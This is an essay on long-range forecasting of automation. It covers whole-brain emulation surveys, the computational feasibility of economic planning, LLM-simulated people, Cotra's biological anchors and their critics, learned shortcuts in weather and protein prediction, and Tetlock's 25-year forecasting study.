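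*What are memories made of?*, a survey of neuroscientists, asked when someone will first emulate the whole brain of a worm, a mouse and a human. For each, participants gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident it would have happened. The table shows the median answers.

| Brain | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

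The date for a human brain is imprecise because participants had to choose from a list that went straight from 2095 to 2125, so someone who expected an emulation in 2112 would have answered 2125. The survey also asked for years instead of probabilities, a format that produced earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys. On the other hand, neuroscientists may not have thought much about how AI could speed up their own field.

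Sandberg and Bostrom were more optimistic. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of this century if tracking neurons' electrical state is enough, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. But they based these dates on trends in computing, so the dates show only when computers might be ready. The worm and the fly suggest that getting the necessary data could take much longer.

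Robin Hanson has long taken emulations seriously and has suggested that they could arrive before any other kind of human-level AI. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he quoted the roadmap's claim that copyable brains could have an "immense" economic impact. His view fits his 2012 estimate that ordinary AI was at least a century from human level. Emulation doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence, so it could arrive first if AI research progressed very slowly.

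Emulations no longer seem likely to come first. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, 83 years before the neuroscientists' date for a human emulation. Even their date for full automation of labour (FAOL), 2098, is earlier. These are different groups answering different questions, and both could be wrong by decades. But emulations would come first only if AI took much longer than its researchers expect or neuroscience moved much faster than neuroscientists expect.

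In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, written long before the roadmap, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1994) estimated that matching a whole brain would take about 10^13 computations a second. He expected personal computers to be that powerful within fifty years. But he thought directly imitating nervous systems would be a very slow route to intelligent machines, partly because "examining working brains is a very tedious process". He expected faster progress from robots that gained abilities a few at a time, although he allowed that new instruments might change this.

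The best argument for Hanson's view is that so few people are directly pursuing emulation, fewer than 500 worldwide by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched a major programme to map brain connections, but its budget of $150 million over five years is tiny compared with spending on AI. If emulation received even 1% of AI's money, the neuroscientists' dates could prove far too late. A successful mouse emulation might attract that much money, but the survey's median date for one is 2065.

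Advances in AI also help emulation, since AI already traces most of the neurons in new wiring diagrams. If human-level AI arrived in the 2040s, it could do much of the remaining neuroscience, and a human emulation might follow well before 2125. But emulation would then be a result of human-level AI rather than the way people first achieved it.

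## Could a computer simulate an economy well enough to run it?

A computer probably couldn't simulate a whole national economy well enough to plan it in detail. Computers can already solve planning problems with more than a hundred million unknown quantities, but planners would also need to know what every business could produce and what everybody wanted, and nobody has written most of that down. People may also change their plans when they hear what the computer predicts, a problem that doesn't arise when simulating worms or neurons.

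### The argument over central planning

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state couldn't plan production sensibly. If it owned all the steel, land and machines, nobody would trade them, so they would have no market prices. An engineer might know that a bridge needs either 1,000 tonnes of steel or 5,000 tonnes of concrete, but without prices she can't tell which choice takes less away from other uses.

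Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no planner could ever have all the information needed to run an economy. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Official statistics omit such knowledge because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. Prices let people benefit from it without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know about the mine.

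The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could imitate a market by trial and error, raising the prices of goods that ran short and lowering the prices of goods left over. Thirty years later he thought a computer could solve the equations in under a second, though he acknowledged that some economies might be too complicated for any computer. A computer that fast would overcome the objection that nobody could solve so many equations, but planners would still need to get the numbers to put in them.

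Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell later defended computerised planning by estimating how long the calculations would take. Suppose an economy has 10 million products, each made directly from about 100 others. The computer starts with a list of everything people are to receive, guesses how much steel, flour and so on this requires, works out what making those inputs requires in turn, and corrects its guess. Twenty rounds of this take 10^7 × 100 × 20 = 2 × 10^10 steps. At ten computer instructions per step, a supercomputer from the mid-1980s could finish in about 17 minutes.

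### Why choosing a plan takes more work

The statistician Cosma Shalizi reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). He asks how long it would take to find the best plan using linear programming. Planners assign each product a value and list the limits on labour, materials and machines. The computer then looks for the quantities of each product that give the highest total value within those limits. The method is called "linear" because doubling output in the model always takes exactly twice the inputs.

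With n products and m limits, the best general guarantee Shalizi cites for the number of steps is proportional to:

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

Here ε is the error planners will accept. If the number of limits grows in step with the number of products, the work grows as n^3.5. Planning for a thousand times as many products therefore takes 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as much work. Accepting a larger error hardly helps, because ε enters the formula only through a logarithm. Allowing an error of 1% instead of one in a million cuts the work by only two-thirds.

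Shalizi starts from an estimate that the Soviet Union had 12 million different products in 1983. In 2012, good software could solve a problem of that size on a desktop computer in a few minutes, and he generously assumes one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to count the same coat in two places as two products. With a thousand places there are 12 billion products, and the time needed to solve the problem rises from one second to 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

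Cockshott and Cottrell's time of 17 minutes is so much shorter because they were solving an easier problem. Shalizi (2012) points out in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* that Cockshott's method adds up the inputs for a plan already chosen. Cockshott's own paper, *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, explicitly leaves aside how planners set their targets. The method also needs a single, settled way of making each product.

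Suppose a bakery can use either two workers and a small oven, or one worker and an oven that takes three times as much electricity. The better choice depends on what else the second worker and the extra electricity could do, and therefore on the rest of the plan. Shalizi seems right that adding up is only one step, which a computer would have to repeat many times to find a good plan.

### Have computers caught up?

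A thousand years is probably too pessimistic now. The n^3.5 formula is an upper limit for all linear problems, and many real ones are easier. Newer methods also use a long series of corrections that each take little computation, which suits modern chips and needs much less memory. In *PDLP*, Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025) tried one such method on eleven very large problems and solved eight to within 1% of the best possible answer, within six days on a single machine. A standard method in the commercial program Gurobi ran out of memory on eight of the eleven.

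*D-PDLP* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) spread similar calculations over eight Nvidia H100 chips and solved a problem with 126 million unknowns in 504 seconds. Shalizi's imaginary Soviet plan has 95 times as many unknowns. It would take about 13 hours if the time grew in proportion to the number of unknowns, and about 130 years if the time grew as that number to the power of 3.5.

The true figure would depend heavily on how the parts of the economy affect each other. Li and colleagues took 591 seconds to solve an electricity-scheduling problem with only about 660,000 unknowns, longer than they took for the one with 126 million, although they required a more accurate answer for the smaller problem. None of their test problems was a plan for an economy. They say their method works best within a single machine because communication between machines is too slow.

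Other estimates vary even more. In 2013 the economist Lucas Engelhardt calculated that the world's 500 fastest supercomputers would need 10.5 quintillion years to divide 80,000 goods among six billion people. Cottrell replied that with a better method, one supercomputer could do it in about five minutes. In *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, Cwik and Engelhardt (2023) accept that the original method was inefficient, but object that Cottrell treated goods as independent, as if a baseball bat were worth the same with or without a ball. They estimate that a computer that does 10^18 FLOP/s would need 108,529 years for 8.2 billion consumers and 373 million goods, roughly the number on Amazon.

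Cwik and Engelhardt published this in a journal of the Austrian school, the tradition of Mises and Hayek, and their assumptions favour their side. They assume that, for every person, any good could affect the value of any other, which takes about 3 × (373 million)² operations per person. Their total also implies about a thousand rounds of guessing and checking. If each person cared about only 10,000 of those goods, the same calculation would take about 41 minutes. But they also leave out transport and drastically simplify production, so 41 minutes isn't a realistic estimate for the whole job either.

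### Fixed costs and preferences

Real production isn't linear. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a lot of fuel however few passengers it carries, so planners can't run a tenth of a flight for a tenth of the cost. Running it is a yes-or-no decision, and each additional decision of this kind doubles the number of possible combinations. No known method finds the best combination quickly in every case. Many of the standard problems that Li and colleagues used originally included such decisions, but the team solved versions that allowed fractions. Airlines settle for a good timetable that may not be the best, and planners could do the same.

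Deciding what to aim for may be harder. The computer needs a weight for every product in every place, so somebody has to decide how many nappies are worth one towel. Shalizi thinks any one planner would have to make up most of these numbers. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but the officials who filled in the details would still be making value judgements. Faster computers don't help with those judgements or settle who should have the authority to make them.

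Markets avoid the problem by letting people respond to what is on the shelves, so producers find out when they have made too many towels. The result isn't neutral, though. Shalizi stresses that a market gives the whims of the rich more weight than the needs of the poor.

### Would it be easier to calculate prices?

Planners might set only prices and leave the other decisions to businesses and households. According to Shalizi, finding the right prices is as hard as finding the whole plan, as far as anyone knows.

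For some markets it may be harder still. In 2009 the computer scientist Xi Chen and colleagues studied markets in which each extra unit of a good is worth the same as the last or less. They proved that finding prices at which supply equals demand is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. They showed how to turn a difficult two-player game into a market whose equilibrium prices give the solution to the game, so a quick method for all such markets would also solve all those games quickly.

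This worst-case result shows that some specially constructed markets would defeat every known method, but not that real markets resemble them. The proof also covers very accurate approximations, but planners might accept prices that were off by a few percent in a typical year.

Computers can find prices for some simple markets fairly easily. In a Fisher market, buyers with fixed budgets compete for fixed amounts of each good. *A Practical GPU-Enhanced Matrix-Free Primal-Dual Method for Large-Scale Conic Programs* (2025) reports that finding prices for 200,000 buyers and 1,000 goods took an average of 22 minutes, while a commercial program took under five minutes. *GPU-Accelerated Conic Quadratic Programming with Local Linear Convergence under Strict Complementarity* (2026) includes tests with up to 10 million buyers and 4,000 goods. *PDHCG* (2025) extends a similar method to Arrow–Debreu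 markets, where people's budgets depend on the prices of the goods they have for sale. But Fisher markets contain no production, so these tests leave out much of what makes planning difficult.

Real traders divide the problem among themselves. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell, who showed that people trading in pairs can get close to an equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of goods. A thousand times as many goods then take a million times as many steps, compared with 30 billion times as many for the central plan. However, the outcome depends partly on who happens to trade with whom, and the method relies on a market, so it doesn't make central planning any easier.

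### How well do simulated people behave?

A government that didn't want to plan everything might still want to test a tax on a simulated population. Economists do this with agent-based models, in which each simulated household or firm follows its own rules. A firm might raise production a little when sales have been good. In 2023, Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published such a model of Austria, with millions of simulated households and firms. When they compared its forecasts with what happened, it could compete with standard economic forecasting models. But standard models often fail to predict recessions, so matching them falls far short of predicting an economy well enough to run it.

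Simulations like this need little computing power. If 10 million agents each need 1,000 operations per quarter, simulating three years 500 times takes 6 × 10^13 FLOP, which an H100 could in theory do in a fraction of a second. Real programs are slower, but computing power clearly isn't what limits their accuracy. Modelers give the agents simple rules because nobody knows which more complicated rules would be correct.

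Language models might make simulated people behave more realistically. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions as each person. It matched the real answers about 69% of the time. Participants who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers. The model was less accurate at predicting their choices in games played for money, which are closer to what an economic planner would want to predict.

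A larger test in 2025 was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues used long questionnaires to build simulated copies of people, then compared the copies with those people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a copy's answers and the person's was only about 0.2, and the copies varied less than real people. The language model may do better on familiar questions about politics and family than on unfamiliar situations. If so, it would be least reliable for new policies, which a government would most want to test.

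Simulating more people wouldn't necessarily help. If each of 1,000 simulated shoppers spends about 10% too much or too little, at random, the error in their average spending is only about 0.3%. But if the language model makes every shopper spend 5% too little, the average will still be 5% too low with a billion shoppers.

Using a model for each decision also takes far more computation than using simple rules. Suppose each decision takes 10^15 FLOP, which is plausible if the model has to read several pages about the person. If 340 million Americans each made 100 decisions a day, simulating one day would take 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than it took to train GPT-4. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre would need about 13 and a half hours at full speed. Simulating ten years under one tax would take it more than five years, and the government would need to repeat that for each tax it wanted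 to compare.

### Missing data and people who react

Modellers create the simulated households in a model of Austria from averages and surveys, so the households lack the local details that Hayek had in mind. Shops and phones now record far more than any statistician could in 1945, which weakens his argument somewhat. But till receipts don't show what a customer would have bought if the shop had stocked it, or what she would pay for a product that doesn't exist yet. Businesses may also lie to planners about what they can produce, and Shalizi notes that mathematics offers no good way to deal with such deception.

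Better data wouldn't stop people from reacting to the forecast. Suppose 10% of households would stock up on flour next week if the government said nothing. If it publishes a forecast, each percentage point in the forecast leads another half a percent of households to stock up. The share that actually does so is then:

actual share = 10% + 0.5 × forecast share

If 10% of people would hoard flour without a forecast, and publishing a forecast adds half the predicted figure, then a government forecast of 10% will lead 15% to hoard. The only forecast that comes true is 20%, because 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 20%. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast can exist under fairly general conditions. But the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react. Publishing the accurate forecast also doubles the hoarding in this example, from 10% to 20%. If people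 react more strongly, so that the multiplier is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the only forecast that comes true is that everybody will hoard flour.

Past behaviour is an unreliable guide to these reactions. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in old data can break down when a government changes policy, because people were responding to the old policy. Companies with their own AI could make reactions even harder to predict. If they try to predict what the government will do, its simulation has to include their predictions, which depend on what they expect the simulation to show. Bigger computers would be available to these companies as well as to the government. A government could keep its forecasts secret, but people would still react to the policies it based on them.

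### Making decisions without simulating the economy

None of this prevents machines from making economic decisions, because people already make them without simulating the economy. A grocer can decide how much ice to order for a hot Saturday by looking at the weather, last summer's sales and the supplier's price, without knowing why the price has gone up.

Shalizi agrees that planning works when the planners have good data, a clear goal and a limited enough problem, and he expects the limit to rise as computers improve. Large companies routinely plan on this scale. They can aim for profit, and they learn much of what they need to know about everyone else from prices. Shalizi quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars looking at the Earth through a telescope that showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly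 green, even in a capitalist country, because most people work inside organisations.

AI could therefore run every one of those organisations even if no computer could predict the whole economy. Hayek thought planners had to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", but his argument applies equally to a machine. A program in the grocery could detect when a supplier was late, learn what local customers liked, and buy at market prices. It could use learned shortcuts where a simulation would be too slow. An economy of such machines might be just as hard to plan from the centre as today's.

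## If simulation stays infeasible, does automation have to wait?

Automation probably doesn't have to wait for simulation. The computing needed to rerun evolution is an estimate of how much human-level intelligence might take at worst. If that much computing is never available, we lose the guarantee that computers will get there eventually, but that's no reason to think methods that need less computing will fail. Automation has to wait only if simulation needs the least computing of any method that works, and so far that doesn't seem to be the case.

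### What an upper limit can show

Suppose a grocer forgets the code to her safe. If it has four digits and each try takes five seconds, she can try all 10,000 codes in about 14 hours, so she will certainly have the safe open by tomorrow. If it has twelve digits, trying them all would take nearly 160,000 years, but she might open the safe much sooner by finding the code written down in a drawer or calling a locksmith. To conclude that the safe will stay shut, she would need some reason to think that the code isn't written down anywhere and that locksmiths can't help.

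The limit also depends on brute force working. Rerunning evolution could fail if intelligence evolved here by luck, or if the simulated world left out something important, so Ahuja and Schmidt call evolution's computing only a "soft upper bound".

If brute-force simulation never becomes feasible, the chance of automation falls only by the chance that simulation was the only way to achieve it.

### Cotra's six anchors

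*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gives one estimate of that chance. Cotra used biology to make six estimates, called anchors, of how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did (a lower standard than full automation). She weighted each anchor by her probability that it describes the least computing that would work with the algorithms of 2020.

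| Anchor | What the estimate assumes | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI needs about 1,000 times the computing that a brain does by age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network learns from year-long examples, but has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
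| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | AI needs as much computing as all animals' nervous systems have ever done | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AI needs even more computation than evolution did. She assumed that in that case transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century.

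The "horizon" is how much experience it takes to judge one attempt at a task. A grocer can tell within seconds whether a reply to a customer makes sense, but it may be months before she knows whether she picked a good supplier. For the three horizon anchors, the total is:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra assumed 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. A medium-horizon example lasts about 32,000 seconds, or a long working day, so her median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP implies roughly 10^14 examples. That number comes from the finding that bigger networks need more examples. In her calculation, doubling the size of the network requires about 1.7 times as many.

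The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI learns much less efficiently than children do. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, learned from an amount of text that would take a person about 100 lifetimes of nonstop reading. She also ruled out amounts of computing that companies had already tried, reasoning that somebody would have built transformative AI by then if they were enough. This raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

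She was also sceptical of the genome anchor. If it were right, training a program to learn new video games the way a person does should have cost only about $2.25 million in 2020, but nobody had managed it.

Added up from the top of the table, the weights reach 35% at the genome anchor and 65% at the medium-horizon anchor, so the midpoint of Cotra's forecast is around 10^34 FLOP, ten million times less than the 10^41 for evolution. If nobody can ever afford 10^41 FLOP, her model loses at most 10 percentage points of probability, mostly from late dates, and its median date hardly changes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought even 10% was too much weight for evolution and suggested 3%.

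Cotra acknowledged that these weights are her own judgement. She thought there was about an 80% chance that the compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but could see how someone might put it closer to a third. The feasibility of rerunning evolution would matter a lot more to that person's forecast.

### From computing to dates

To turn the anchors into dates, Cotra estimated how quickly chips would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend on them, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing required. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. The next year, Tom Davidson added AI's help with AI research to the model, and its median moved from 2053 to 2043.

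Alexander revisits the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He concludes that Cotra was close on chip prices and spending but badly wrong about how fast algorithms would improve. Her main source was a paper which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed only about 30%, because researchers can probably improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities a transformative AI would need. According to Epoch AI, the actual figure for the most advanced models has been about 200% a year. AlexNet's task was already easy by 2020, and harder tasks left much more room for improvement.

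People in the field combine the two kinds of progress into "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. By the Epoch AI figures Alexander cites, each year computing grows 3.6-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold.

The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, so reaching the medium-horizon anchor required growth of 11.5 orders of magnitude. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would get there in 11 years, in 2031. Growth of 2.5-fold a year, roughly the pace in Davidson's version, would take 29 years, until 2049. (Alexander says the older models expected 3.6-fold growth, which would give 2041. This looks like a slip, since he gives the same figure for computing alone.) When John Crox reran Davidson's full model with Epoch AI's numbers in 2025, he got a forecast of AGI in 2030.

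The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's conclusion mostly follows from assuming that computers will keep improving. If they do, any method eventually becomes feasible, however absurd. This is a good objection to the evolution anchor, which would need far more energy than the world uses even with the best possible ordinary chips. It is much weaker against the medium-horizon anchor. If algorithmic progress made AI training three times as efficient each year, training would be about 180,000 times as efficient after eleven years, and meeting that anchor in 2031 would take about 1.7 × 10^29 actual operations. That is only about five times what the Colossus 2 data centre could do in nine months.

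Algorithms might not keep improving that fast, and enough computing doesn't guarantee a working AI. Epoch AI describes Cotra's framework as treating computing as a key bottleneck. But a company also needs the right data and a way to give the AI a huge number of attempts at the job.

### Does biology say anything about machines?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that engineered systems use resources differently from evolved ones. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but it would be silly to predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He thought it was no more reasonable to expect AGI once computers can match the amount of computation done by a brain, or by evolution. He also thought researchers would find new methods that forecasts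 based on steady algorithmic progress leave out, so he expected AGI well before 2050.

The history of such forecasts gives him some support. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec used the brain's speed in 1988 to predict AGI by 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method and got the late 2020s. The brain didn't change between Moravec's two forecasts, so an estimate that moved by thirty years must depend heavily on other assumptions.

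Holden Karnofsky replies in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the model is useful for setting limits, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. One can think AI probably won't need more computing than all the animals that ever lived without believing it will work like a brain. This seems right about evolution, but it doesn't support the median of 2052, which depends on the anchors in the middle.

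Alexander thinks that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind has happened yet, and that progress has been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed. But he also thinks Yudkowsky is turning out to be right that either existing methods would work soon or researchers would find better ones before 2050. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is more critical. It says that estimating how much computing power AGI needs is the hard part, and that when Daniel Kokotajlo built on Cotra's model, he discarded the anchors and used his own estimate.

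Whether automation has to wait doesn't depend much on who is right in this argument, though. Yudkowsky objects that engineers may find a method that needs far less compute than biology suggests, and if he is right, the infeasibility of simulation matters even less.

Jennifer Lin raises the opposite objection, which would matter more. She argues that present methods may be missing something, and that finding it could take a paradigm shift more than thirty years away. Cotra considered two ways present methods could fall short. The usual training method, which makes many small corrections to a network, might get stuck on mediocre solutions and never reach a transformative one. Or it might work, but only with a much bigger network or much more experience than she had allowed for. She gave a 10% chance that AI needs more computing than evolution did, and could see someone giving 25%, but not 50%.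 Part of her reason was that AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computing than evolution used to produce the same abilities.

If AI is missing an ability, it is probably the ability to learn from little experience. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, needed about 10,000 human lifetimes of practice. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce animals that learn faster, and engineers may not match them soon. But most work may not require it. Once an AI has learned to run a grocery, a company can copy it to a million groceries, so even 10,000 lifetimes of practice come to about four months per shop. Slow learning is a bigger problem in jobs that keep changing, or where nobody can practise safely.

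### Weather and proteins

Scientists have already replaced some computationally demanding simulations with programs that learn to predict the result. Weather forecasting is probably the best example. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them, a few minutes at a time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts takes about an hour to produce a ten-day forecast this way on a supercomputer.

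In 2023, Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network trained on 39 years of past weather. It uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the next six hours in one step, then repeats this out to ten days. The full forecast takes under a minute on a single AI chip. It was more accurate than the European Centre's main forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, such as the temperature at a particular height several days ahead.

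Some of the saving comes from GraphCast's coarser map of the world. Training also took 32 chips about four weeks, as much chip time as 1.3 million forecasts, but a weather service has to train the model only once. The European Centre has run its own learned model alongside the conventional one since February 2025, and says the learned model uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast.

The difference is even bigger for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The brute-force way to find the shape is to simulate every atom as the chain folds. In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research did this for 12 proteins on Anton, a supercomputer built for the purpose, and the simulated chains folded into the shapes measured in laboratories. But none of the proteins had more than 80 amino acids, and all fold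 unusually fast. Anton could simulate roughly 10 microseconds a day, so a protein that takes a full second to fold would have taken about 270 years to simulate.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. In a 2020 contest on proteins whose shapes hadn't been published, its typical error was about one ångström, which is less than the width of an atom. The next best method's typical error was 2.8 ångströms. Training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, and predicting the shape of a protein with 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics chip.

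Someone in 2011 who looked at the computing power needed to simulate protein folding would have guessed that computers were many decades from predicting protein shapes. They would have been wrong because a shortcut made the simulation unnecessary, and the computing power needed to simulate evolution may mislead people about AI for the same reason. But the successes with weather and proteins don't show that every process has a shortcut. People hear about these cases because the shortcuts worked, and nobody has found one that predicts the weather on a particular day three months ahead.

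### What the shortcuts depend on

Both programs depended on the slow methods they now outperform. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured over half a century. It also compares each protein with its relatives in other species, which lets it use the results of evolution's trial and error. Its accuracy drops sharply when biologists know of fewer than about 30 related proteins. It gives only the final shape, so a biologist who wants to know how the protein folds into it still needs a simulation or an experiment.

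The 39 years of weather data that GraphCast trained on came partly from simulation too. Weather stations and satellites leave gaps, and the European Centre fills them with a physics model. GraphCast also starts each new forecast from the Centre's estimate of current conditions, which comes from the same kind of model.

Learned models can fail when something happens that wasn't in their data. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing the strongest tropical cyclones from the training data of another weather model, FourCastNet. Without them, it underestimated the most powerful storms. It did better when they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, apparently because it could apply what it had learned from storms in other oceans. A model trained on similar cases elsewhere may therefore handle a new one, but relying on it for anything unprecedented is risky.

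Nobody could train a shortcut to evolution in this way, because there is no record of what billions of generations of animals sensed and did. But automation only has to reproduce evolution's result, people's ability to do useful work, and people have left a huge record of their work in books, websites, software and videos. A language model learns from that record much as AlphaFold learned from measured proteins, so it doesn't have to repeat the most computationally demanding part, which evolution and thousands of years of culture have already done.

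This also suggests that automation could be slow where much less data exists, such as on tacit knowledge or on how a shelf-stacker feels a carton starting to slip. Robots could practise in a simulated stockroom, which isn't easy to build but takes very little computing compared with simulating the history of life.

### Which anchors still look plausible

*My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong discussion, estimates that training Anthropic's Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP. The figure is an outsider's rough guess, but it is only twice the largest run that Epoch AI has documented. If algorithms have tripled in efficiency every year since 2020, the same training would have taken about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with the algorithms Cotra had in mind.

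This is about 70 times the median of the lifetime anchor. AI hasn't changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so the lifetime anchor now looks too low. It isn't ruled out, though, because Cotra's range around that median was very wide, and companies may need years to make full use of a model that is already good enough.

The evolution anchor looks much too high, at least for computer work. Cotra estimates that all the world's animals together do 10^27 FLOP in under two minutes. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, Mythos should be about as capable as the first tiny, jellyfish-like animals with neurons. Instead, it completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. This comparison overstates the engineers' efficiency, because Mythos learned from human writing and evolution had nothing like that to start from. But future AI will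 have that text too, so this is no reason to expect it to need 10^41 FLOP. The case against the anchor is weaker for physical work, where there is less data to learn from and robots still fail at many household tasks.

The long-horizon anchor also looks less likely than it did in 2020. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, and companies then train them further on longer tasks, but nobody has trained one on anything like 10^14 year-long examples. The models can still do some work that takes a person a day or more, so skills learned on shorter tasks seem to carry over to longer ones, at least in software.

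Alexander instead concludes that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and still isn't AGI. But Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples an AI learns from, not of the tasks it can do afterwards. If next-word prediction followed by a modest amount of practice on longer tasks produces an AI that can work for days, the short-horizon anchor becomes more plausible.

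We may find out soon. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest training runs will reach the short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP around mid-2027 and the medium-horizon median in late 2030. If AI is still far from transformative a few years after that, the best explanation would be that present methods are missing something, as Lin suspects. Much more of the probability should then move to the long-horizon and evolution anchors.

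## How much should forecasts over decades be trusted?

Forecasts over decades deserve some trust, but much less than their exact dates suggest. Experts have beaten simple guesswork over 25 years on some questions, and a few twentieth-century writers got nearly half of their predictions about the distant future right. But researchers have properly tested few long-range forecasts, and AI forecasters have made big mistakes in both directions. Nobody has a record of successfully forecasting full automation, because it hasn't happened anywhere.

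### A 25-year test

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated people to estimate the chance of certain political changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. Some questions were about whether particular countries would declare they had nuclear weapons. Others, asked only in 1997, were about whether borders would move through war, negotiation or secession. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers after the last of them came due in 2022.

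They used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the change happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
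| Other people's average score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Experts' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Other people's forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 45% | 27% |

The experts on nuclear weapons did clearly better than other people, but the experts on borders had no advantage. Both groups beat a rule that gave every country the average rate of change, which is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that rate in advance.

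Forecasts on both subjects got less accurate the further ahead they reached, and accuracy fell about 2.5 times as fast for borders. If that decline continued, border forecasts more than about fifty years ahead would be no more accurate than answering 50% to every question.

This is the best evidence available on forecasts over such long periods, but it is limited. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a chance of being right, and they acknowledge that the questions were easy and the period fairly calm.

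Full automation seems harder to forecast than the spread of nuclear weapons or changes to borders. The spread of nuclear weapons depends on a few well-understood factors, such as whether a country has a weapons programme and whether it feels threatened. Nobody has identified equally reliable factors for AI. Automation also depends on laws and politics, as borders do, and AI is changing much faster than the subjects Tetlock asked about.

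### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from old long-range forecasts rather than wait another 25 years to check new ones, but he could learn very little.

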